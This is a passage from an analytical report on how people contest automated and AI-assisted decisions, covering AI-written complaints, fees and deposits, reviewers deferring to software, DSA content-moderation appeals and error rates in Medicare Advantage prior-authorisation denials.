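People were using software to contest parking tickets years before ChatGPT. Joshua Browder, a student from London, launched the chatbot DoNotPay in 2015. It asked users a few questions, such as whether the parking signs were clearly visible, to work out whether they could appeal, then guided them through the process. Quartz's *An AI-powered chatbot has overturned 160,000 parking tickets* reported that the chatbot had taken on 250,000 cases in London and New York and won 64% of them.

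*Robot lawyer developer claims to have won 160,000 parking appeals* (2016), in the British trade journal Parking Review, attributed the same figures to Browder himself. They are a little odd, because Quartz valued the cancelled tickets at around $4 million, or $25 each, which is well below a normal parking fine in either city. Even if the success rate is right, it may owe more to the screening questions, which turned away people who had no grounds, than to the quality of the letters.

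DoNotPay later sold subscriptions and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. The FTC also objected to a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address, according to its letters to people who commented on the case.

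The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order concerns advertising and does not establish how well the parking appeals worked. Users can't easily judge this either, since someone who loses an appeal rarely knows whether the letter or the case was weak.

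### Counts and impressions

The most thorough counts come from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that cases involving someone without a lawyer averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Their share of civil cases, near 11% for two decades, rose to 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports a further 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 random complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

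Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this evidence cannot prove that AI caused the rise in filings. Shah and Levy agree that they have not identified a causal effect, though they still call the increase "technology-driven". Everyone got access to chatbots at once, so there is no comparison group. But filings exceeded their previous peak in all but six states, and the growth came in the types of case where drafting is most of the work. A local or legal change would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

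However, these are mostly new lawsuits rather than objections to a decision. The number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. In Social Security cases, where people typically challenge a refusal of benefits, *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points. So the best evidence that AI leads people to start disputes does not show that it leads them to contest decisions.

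German social courts are a closer match, because they hear challenges to refused benefits. Some had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed most of the rise to AI, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Some of the letters were over 4,000 pages long.

In Britain, several bodies have counted large increases, but AI is only one possible reason for them:

- Claims to employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The link to AI is the judges' view.
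- The Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists housing reform and greater awareness of rights as causes alongside AI.
- Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов. But in October 2022 a change in the law also let tenants go to the ombudsman without first waiting eight weeks or involving a politician.

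Other reports rely on what staff have noticed. An annual report by Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales mentions an increase in social services complaints that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ireland's data protection regulator has also seen a surge in complaints, and advises people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian, cites a British MP's caseworker, who thinks AI had a part in about half of the office's emails, and an association of council lawyers, which says most complaints are now ten times as long as before.

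Staff may be right to feel overwhelmed even where the number of submissions has barely risen. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in a year, only 5% above the previous peak. In the collection by Schmitz and colleagues, 90% of the surges involved longer or more complicated submissions, and 60% involved a greater number of submissions. A contest rate doesn't measure length or complexity, so it counts a 200-page objection the same as a two-line one.

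Much of the evidence in that collection is opinion. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. Just 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for surges, so they make no claim about how common surges are.

### Success rates

People who use software to write objections do not seem to win more often. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the chances of claimants in the German social courts had improved. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases in the US federal courts that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before the spread of AI and 63% afterwards, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

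*The New Pro Se* found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints most likely to be AI-written and 53.6% of the others, although the first group cited more law. About 48% of the first group ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the rest. Win rates were 6.4% and 8.4% respectively, but so few plaintiffs won that this difference could easily be due to chance.

Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, because the success rate held steady as objections increased. The mix of outcomes did not worsen noticeably, as it should have if easier drafting had attracted mainly hopeless cases. In the Dallas trial, owners whom the letter prompted to protest likewise won almost as often as the others. So far, making it easier to object seems to have brought in people whose cases are about as good as those of people who already objected.

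### When objecting costs almost nothing

That may not last if the cost of contesting keeps falling. In the example of the £200 charge, only wrongly charged people contested when it cost £60, and 90% of them won. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £10, everyone contests, because even a correctly charged person gains £30 on average. The overturn rate falls to 27%, and two-thirds of the successful objections come from people who were charged correctly.

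Software that writes objections can greatly help people with wrong charges. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, objecting cost £60 in the first group and £200 in the second, and ten wrong charges remained in the first group and all 100 in the second. If software reduces the costs to £6 and £20, everyone in both groups objects, and ten wrong charges remain in each. But the contest rate would then be 100% in both groups whether the authority's software made mistakes in 1% of cases or in half of them.

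The overturn rate would still depend on errors, rising from 27% to 34% if the share of wrong charges doubled to 20%. But it would also rise to 34% if reviewers became more lenient and cancelled 28% of correct charges instead of 20%.

Better advice from chatbots wouldn't solve this. A user who learns that a charge looks correct and that an objection has only a 20% chance of success still has a good reason to put in effort worth £10 for a possible £200. If a chatbot refused to write the letter, much as DoNotPay's questions turned people away, the user could try another one.

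The gap closes only if both groups have the software. If only the first group uses it, the contest rates are 100% and zero, and the authority's files are more misleading than before. The evidence on who benefits is mixed. *The New Pro Se* found that 79.4% of AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others, so the tools seem to reach newcomers. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, a rough measure of poverty, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Given the total number of filings, that implies filings rose by about 30% with a waiver and about 70% without one. The chatbot in the property tax trial by Holz and colleagues also helped disadvantaged households less. Schmitz and colleagues add that the most capable systems cost money, which could widen such differences.

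### Fees, deposits and limits

Institutions have good reasons to want fewer or shorter objections. In October 2026, the British Columbia appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). When a judge spends time on a long and irrelevant filing, other litigants get less of it.

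In theory, software makes a fee work better. When contesting cost the two groups £60 and £200, no single fee could separate right from wrong charges in both. When software cuts those costs to £6 and £20, any fee between £34 and £160 does so, because effort no longer differs much between people. The contest rate would then match the authority's error rate again.

In practice, a fee makes the ability to object depend on money instead of effort. Someone with £30 in the bank can't pay a £50 fee, however strong their case. A fee also doesn't deter people when the stakes are high, since the rise in American lawsuits happened despite a $405 filing fee. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing AI-generated requests. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications.

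A deposit refunded to objectors who win is better at deterring only people who were correctly charged. Suppose contesting takes £10 of effort and a £50 deposit. A correctly charged person loses the deposit 80% of the time, at an average cost of £40. That is more than the £30 they could otherwise expect to gain, so they don't object. A wrongly charged person loses it only 10% of the time, at an average cost of £5. A deposit would still exclude people who can't spare £50 for a few months. It would also deter anyone whose chance of winning is below 24%, including a wrongly charged person who has lost the receipt.

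Making the loser pay afterwards has a similar effect. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, has urged British judges to use costs orders against AI-generated litigation. These orders require no cash in advance, but a person with modest savings may be deterred by a bill of unknown size, while someone with no assets has little to lose.

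Limits on the number of filings per person would stop the few people who file constantly but do little about the many who object once, which matters because AI-flagged complaints come disproportionately from newcomers. If the limits also applied to representatives, they would restrict charities and unions that object on behalf of many people.

Some British bodies have begun to limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template. These rules look like the least harmful restriction, because length is a large part of the problem and, as the Boston trial suggests, a good form also makes objecting easier. They are hardest on people with complicated cases. Requiring people to appear in person would stop software completely, but it would also exclude many people who are disabled, live far away or can't leave work.

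Schmitz and colleagues expect authorities to choose such obstacles anyway, because they are quick to introduce, while redesigning a service can take years. They also point out that some obstacles stop working as AI improves. For example, picture puzzles no longer reliably block bots. An obstacle that software can get past but some people cannot will mostly keep out people without software.

### Refusals written by software

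The other option is to process objections faster. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, usually for a single step. Wiltshire Council, for example, is considering AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. According to 凤凰网, people in the field expect that public bodies will need AI to filter AI-written text, while humans still check facts and make the final decision. Reviewers often defer to a machine's recommendation, so how much the human adds depends on whether they look beyond the summary.

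Automated review of objections still lets everyone object, but it can make objecting pointless. Suppose an automated reviewer cancels 5% of contested £200 charges, chosen without regard to whether they are wrong. Each person can then expect to gain £10 by contesting. If software cuts the effort of objecting to the equivalent of £6, everyone still objects, and 95% are refused. About 95 of every 100 people with wrong charges still have to pay. An authority that looked only at its 5% overturn rate could wrongly conclude that almost all its original decisions were correct.

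Automated customer service can also make objecting harder before any review begins. *'Trapped in AI loop'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 28 Belgian ombudsman services warned in October 2026 that growing numbers of people get stuck in chatbots and rigid web forms and often give up on asserting their rights. The services received over 117,000 questions and complaints in the previous year, nearly 10,000 more than the year before that, and this total excludes people who gave up before reaching an ombudsman.

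## How a contested decision is reviewed

The value of an objection depends on who reviews it, what material they have, what test they apply, how long they take and whether the decision applies in the meantime. An English parking tribunal does well on most of these points, since it is independent and the vehicle's owner pays nothing until it has ruled. A shop that reviews a refused refund by putting the same question to the same chatbot does well only on speed.

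### The same system, a colleague or an outsider

The easiest way to review a decision is to run the software again. If the system has no randomness and nothing else has changed, it will give the same answer, so a re-run helps only people who have corrected their data. Many AI systems do vary from one run to the next, so a re-run can reverse a decision by chance. If a model refuses a borderline application 70% of the time, 30% of re-runs will overturn a refusal without anyone having checked whether it was right. Someone who can ask five times has an 83% chance of at least one approval.

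Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that a review should establish whether a particular decision followed the rules. Under their proposal, the organisation would write its legal duties in a form that a program can check, and record the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the system used.

Aler Tubella and co-authors use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline first said that the algorithm had acted autonomously. Germany's competition authority cleared Lufthansa but gave that argument no weight. A checkable rule might require the cheapest seats to sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. Comparing the sales record with this rule could reveal a breach, whereas running the pricing software again would only reproduce the high fare.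 They expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world, so it suits decisions about fares better than decisions about hate speech.

An employee of the same organisation can notice information the software never received. But the employee works under the same rules and targets, and in Shavell's model an appeal is worthless if the reviewer wants the same result as the first decider. Internal review should therefore work better for mistakes the organisation would like to correct, such as a payment credited to the wrong customer, than for mistakes that make it money. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance on European data protection law points to an internal review but does not specify how to carry it out.

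An independent body has less reason to protect the original decision, but it is slower and usually depends on the organisation to hand over the file.

People who have considered the subject tend to want something like an ordinary appeal. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government that discussed contesting algorithmic decisions. The submissions disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals and involve the same processes as contesting a human decision. They also asked for an accessible process and clarity about what people can contest. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, some of which would have to run the reviews, so they are weak evidence of what benefit claimants or suspended drivers want.

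### Three readings of an overturned decision

Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, claimants contest 100 of the refusals and reviewers reverse 60. There are three possible reasons for each reversal:

- **The refusal was wrong on the original file.** The claimant had sent a payslip and the software misread it.
- **New documents changed the answer.** The claimant had not sent a doctor's letter, and the refusal was reasonable until the letter arrived.
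- **The office gave way to save money.** Defending the refusal would have cost more than paying the claim.

If the 60 reversals divide into 20, 25 and 15, the error rate found through contests is at least 2% on the strictest count. Adding the 25 refusals that new documents showed to be wrong gives 4.5%. Counting all 60 reversals gives 6%, which is too high, because some of the 15 abandoned refusals may have been correct. All three figures leave out silent errors.

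If an office refuses a claim without seeing a doctor's letter, whether the refusal was wrong depends on the rules. The office decided correctly on what it had if the claimant was required to supply the letter, but the refusal was wrong from the start if the office had a duty to ask for it. Better software would fix misread payslips, but only a clearer request for evidence would bring in doctors' letters earlier.

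Concessions are the hardest to interpret. If it takes £50 of staff time to defend a £70 parking charge, a council that cares only about money will concede whenever its chance of winning is below 71%, so it will cancel many charges that are probably correct. The extreme case is the United States, where contested "math error" notices are cancelled automatically, so a cancellation is no evidence of whether the notice was right. An organisation can also concede when the person contesting the decision has a strong case, to avoid a ruling that would help everyone else in the same position. The reversal then looks like the correction of a single mistake, although the organisation may have made the same mistake in thousands of other cases.

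A decision may be overturned because it was careless, because paperwork was missing, or because the policy is to pay anyone who complains. A reviewer could separate the first two reasons by deciding twice, once on the original file and again with the new documents, and recording both answers. Without such a record, a high overturn rate, like those of some American health insurers, could result from any of the three.

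### When the reviewer follows the machine

A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be agreeing with the software without properly checking its decisions. European regulators anticipated this problem and said that a "token review" does not count as human involvement.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. He concluded that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

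Later experiments support his doubts. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI or a neutral one chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. In another randomised experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, apparently because flagging an error made more work.

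Neither experiment involved a contested decision, and an objection may make reviewers more sceptical by giving them an argument against the machine's answer. But the second result should concern any office where upholding a decision takes one click and reversing it takes a written justification.

Suppose half of 100 contested decisions are wrong, and a careful reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, for a total of 55 reversals. If the reviewer instead accepts the software's answer without thinking in 80% of cases and reviews the rest carefully, the total falls to 11, and 41 of the 50 wrong decisions stand. Management could mistake the lower overturn rate for a sign that the software had improved. To check its reviewers, management could include decisions it knows are wrong and count how many they reverse. It could also hide the software's answer until the reviewer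 has written down their own.

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that adding a human can make it harder to know what to object to. An official can misuse a good recommendation and make a bad decision, or make up for a bad recommendation. The affected party then needs to know both how the software reached its answer and how the official used it.

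### Explanations and evidence

Huang and Grote ask what information a person needs in order to demand that an organisation revoke a decision. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. For their purposes the lower standard is enough, so the person only has to show a serious possibility of error.

The most common kind of automated explanation often doesn't help people contest a decision. A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what change in their data would have changed the result, such as "you would have got an interview with one more internship". That helps with the next application, but it assumes the rejection was correct. Someone contesting the rejection needs to know whether a change that should make no difference would have changed the result. For example, if the same application would have succeeded from a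 white candidate, the rejected candidate has a reason to demand a review, even though they can't use that information to improve a future application.

Both explanations can be true of the same decision, and the company chooses which to give. It has an obvious reason to mention the internship. Requiring the company to test every forbidden factor would take many tests because the factors can combine. For example, software might treat a Black man and a white woman no differently from a Black woman but still prefer a white man. Three yes-or-no factors give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Counterfactual explanations are also a poor way to find errors in the data or the calculation. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model.

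In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, proposes something similar based on 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, on subjects such as hiring, credit, housing, policing and welfare. He recorded how much evidence each challenger had obtained about the system. "Partial" access meant seeing the system's outputs or a pattern in them, and "full" access also included the inputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment for the challenger, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

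Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 1 of the 11 in which they had no access to evidence, 56 of the 58 in which they had partial access, and 45 of the 51 in which they had full access. All six losses with full access were American suits against online platforms, which federal law largely shields from liability for what their users post. The quality of the explanation made little difference. Four challengers had received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

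The gap between 9% and 97% does not measure how much evidence helps a challenger, and Stewart does not claim that it does. For example, suppose 60 people bring strong cases and all win, while 60 bring weak cases and all lose. Judges order the company to disclose evidence in 54 of the strong cases and six of the weak ones. Challengers with evidence then win 90% of the time and those without it 10%, although the evidence did not change any result.

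The way Stewart chose and classified the cases makes this problem worse. He searched regulators' published enforcement actions, which rarely include investigations that came to nothing. In borderline cases, he counted a challenger as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claim was general. People with stronger cases can usually be more specific. He classified all the cases himself. At least three of the losses without evidence concerned Uber and Lyft drivers whose contracts required arbitration, so evidence about the software would not have got them into court.

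Among the cases still under way, Stewart lists 17 without access to evidence and 30 with partial access. If all 17 succeeded and all 30 failed, both groups would have a 64% success rate. That is very unlikely, but the 9% is based on only 11 cases, or 13 in some of Stewart's own tables.

Hardly anyone in the sample won without evidence, so a challenger who cannot get any has poor prospects in court. But the data do not show that giving everyone evidence would produce a success rate near 97%. The Dallas property tax trial comes closer to testing that. Owners who received evidence by post protested more often but did not win more often, so the evidence seems to have helped mainly by bringing in people who would not otherwise have protested.

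Under Stewart's proposal, a rejected applicant would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system and could test up to 50 altered versions of their application on it. In his invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She could then appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. The result would not reverse the decision by itself, so Stewart, like Huang and Grote, asks for enough evidence to start a review.

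Stewart expects few people to use the right, since Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, a number equal to 4% of active credit users. More people may use it than he expects if a chatbot can run the 50 tests for them. Without such help, he accepts that many people would need a trained adviser, so this right would also favour those who can find one.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

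Online platforms review far more contests than any court. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 adds independent dispute bodies certified by national regulators. Users can also contest a platform's refusal to remove something they reported. The platform's original decision usually stays in effect during the review.

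The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. It omits the total number of decisions, so it gives no contest rate. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms rather than because of a report of illegal content, so internal reviewers mostly check whether the company applied its own rules.

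In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their decisions, in whole or part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. This figure comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, in which the blogger Kieran Maynard added up the platforms' reports. It may not be a real increase from the earlier 30%, because these were the first reports in a common format. Categories and labels previously varied between services, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains.

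Reversal rates differ widely between companies. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. These rates are not a reliable measure of how often each company makes mistakes, because a seller can often answer a removal with a document the site didn't have, whereas a video is the same when it is reviewed again. YouTube may also be more accurate, or stricter with people who complain. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly send plainly unfounded ones. YouTube did this 1.5 million times in the half-year, compared with 7 million complaints.

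Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. The bodies decided 7,770 of them, ruling against the platform in 85.5%. The Commission reported 52% for the first half of 2025. One such body's reports suggest a reason for the large gap.

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the decision followed the platform's policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. The centre made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed the content in 2,907 of them and overturned the platform in 1,714 of those, or 59%. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

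| Reviewer | Period | Contests decided | Reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Outside bodies | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
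| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% | Appeals Centre Europe |

Counting defaults as reversals raises the centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%, so the 85.5% rate for all outside bodies probably includes many defaults too. A default shows only that the platform did not hand over the file. Even if the centre judged every file it received correctly, the platform could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of all 10,285 decisions. The 59% rate might not apply to the missing files, since the platforms control which ones they send.

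Almost half of the cases behind the 59% concerned reported hate speech that a platform had left up, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. For removed posts, the overturn rate was 52% (306 of 591).

Evidence is missing most often in disputes about suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content needed to review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. In some cases the platforms said they could not find the content, even though the user had supplied the agreed identifying details. When a user wins by default, the platform does not have to comply. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that platforms must engage with the dispute bodies in good faith but are not bound by their rulings. The centre still lacks consistent data on how often platforms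 carry them out.

Even a binding ruling would often come late, because the centre takes 65 days on average. A photographer from Czechia who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got the picture back on Facebook in March 2026. Someone who earns €50 a day through an account would lose €3,250 if it were suspended for 65 days, and would not get that money back when the account was reinstated.

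Fiala and Husovec tested an early version of the EU's out-of-court dispute system in a laboratory game. Users paid a fee to complain and got it back if they won, the platform paid for the reviews it lost, and the rulings were binding. The prospect of outside review made the platform's decisions more accurate. The final law made the rulings non-binding and the user's fee optional, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

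Users can choose between dispute bodies, so any body that charges them is at a disadvantage. Hungary's body, which charged about €10, dropped its fee in March 2026. All eleven bodies are now free to users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. The fee in the experiment worked like a refundable deposit, and without it people have little reason to hold back a weak case. Sullivan and colleagues fear that the system now rewards quantity over quality. Their view comes from running a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, and they give no figures for how many weak cases the free service attracts. The platforms' failure to send files is better documented.

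The European Commission's external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) lists the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of rulings among five areas that need work. The Commission has since obtained a commitment from Meta to make reporting and internal complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram, which spares the company a possible fine. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvement superficial because the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved.

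## Estimating errors among decisions nobody contested

An authority's own files set a lowest and a highest possible error rate. As in the example of the 1,000 penalties, the lowest is the contest rate *k* times the overturn rate *r*. For the highest, suppose that reviewers reverse every wrong decision that reaches them and no right ones. Any other errors must then be among the share 1 − *k* that nobody contested, and anything from none to all of those decisions may be wrong. So

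*kr* ≤ error rate ≤ *kr* + (1 − *k*).

At the benefits office, people contested 100 of 1,000 refusals and reviewers reversed 60 of those, so the error rate across all refusals could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The gap between the two limits is always 1 − *k*, so it depends only on the share of people who object.

Careless reviewers shift the range without widening it much. If they reverse a share *s* of the wrong decisions they see and a share *f* of the right ones, the share of contested decisions that are wrong is (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which replaces *r* in the formula. With *s* = 90% and *f* = 20%, as in the earlier example of the £200 charge, an overturn rate *r* of 60% means that 57% of the contested decisions were wrong. The range becomes 5.7% to 95.7%.

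### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has some of the best public data for trying this out. Medicare is the federal insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than half of them now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum per person, so an insurer that refuses care keeps the money it would have spent. For expensive treatment, the insurer usually requires *prior authorisation*, meaning that the doctor must get its approval before treating the patient. A refusal stands unless the patient or doctor appeals to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent body.

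Software and people share these decisions. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recall that the insurers it investigated all insisted that humans make every final denial. The subcommittee had also found signs that staff may have felt pressure to follow the machine's recommendation. It reports that in 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", which still required a doctor or nurse to verify the evidence. The company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating the process in several ways. These figures do not separate the effect of the software from that of a stricter policy.

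KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives the national totals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in whole or part, which was 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, at least partly. If reversals count as errors, at least 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3% of refusals were wrong, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed another 88.5%, about 3.6 million, and if all of those were wrong too, the share rises to its upper limit of 97.8%.

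The range is just as wide for individual insurers, and the lower limits depend mostly on how often members appeal. Members of Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated group of doctors, appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals. Kaiser's error rate was therefore between 0.8% and 99.2%. CVS Health had the highest appeal rate, 19.9%. Even if it reversed only 51.0% of appeals, the lowest share at any insurer KFF lists, at least 10.1% of its refusals were wrong. A regulator comparing proven errors would find a rate at CVS more than ten times Kaiser's, although these data don't rule out a higher true error rate at Kaiser. Kaiser's patients may settle more disagreements with their doctors without appealing, or they may give up more often.

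### 250 denials drawn by lot

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has narrowed the range once, for a single week. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, to list every denial from 1 to 7 June 2019. It then drew a random sample of 250 from roughly 12,500 denials of prior authorisation, of which 247 were suitable.

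Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules read each file. When a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the file too. If that doctor thought the treatment necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the case counted as a wrongful refusal.

The inspectors read 247 files and estimated that 13.3% of the refusals concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 8.9% and 19.3%. In KFF's data for 2019, 7.5% of refusals were appealed and more than 80% of those were overturned, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals on appeal. From those data alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from 6% to 98.5%.

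The audit also allows a rough comparison of error rates among appealed and unappealed refusals. If 13.3% of refusals were wrong and appeals corrected 6%, the remaining 7.3%, a little over half of the errors, were never appealed. That gives an error rate of about 8% among the 92.5% of refusals that nobody appealed, against more than 80% among those that were appealed. People evidently chose their appeals with some skill, as Shavell's model predicts.

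The sample suggests that the silent share was larger. Only 2.8% of the refusals were both wrong under the coverage rules and reversed within three months. The insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that was appealed, so the 10.5% that were wrong but not reversed were silent errors, about four-fifths of all the wrongful refusals. One 64-year-old patient had a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. The panel thought a $150 scan was necessary to rule out an aneurysm, but the insurer wanted an x-ray first, and its refusal still stood when the inspectors asked for the file.

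Several things could explain the gap between the 6% and the 2.8%. KFF counts every reversal, including partial ones and those made because the insurer received new documents or chose to give way, whereas the inspectors counted a reversal only if they thought the request met the rules. The figures also cover different insurers and periods. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the plausible range for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%. "Half or more" is a safer description of the silent share than either estimate.

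The definition of an error is also open to dispute. Insurers could use their own clinical criteria as long as these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, and the inspectors could not tell whether the regulator would have allowed a rule such as "x-ray first". On the insurers' reading, some of the 13.3% were correct refusals. Other features of the audit push the estimate down. One doctor could end a case by finding the treatment unnecessary, but it took three to find it necessary. The reviewers also had only the records the insurers sent, so a patient whose doctor had left out a vital test result would count as correctly refused.

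An audit also goes out of date. A federal rule that applied from 2024 clarified that prior authorisation may not make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare, which turned some permitted refusals into errors. That year, appeals alone reversed 9.3% of refusals, above the low end of the 2019 estimate. Insurers may have been making more mistakes, or more of the people wrongly refused may have been appealing. Nobody has repeated the 2019 audit across all services. According to HHS OIG, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, reviews a sample of denials in its yearly audits but does not calculate the rate of wrongful ones.

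The inspectors drew a second sample of 250 refusals to pay doctors and hospitals for care already given, of which 183 were suitable. They judged 18.1% of these wrong, and insurers had reversed 6.3% within three months. Insurers reported reversing 258,524 payment denials on appeal in 2018, about 0.5% of the 56.2 million they had issued. Much of the difference probably arises because doctors under contract with an insurer object through a "dispute" rather than an appeal. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* cites an appeal rate of 1% for 2014 to 2016, but that figure also includes payment denials, so comparing it with KFF's 7.5% for 2019 would suggest a sevenfold rise that may never have happened.

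An insurer refused a $108 physiotherapy bill because its system picked the wrong tax number for the clinic. It noticed the error only when the inspectors asked for the payment file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

### Nursing facilities, where 95% of appeals succeed

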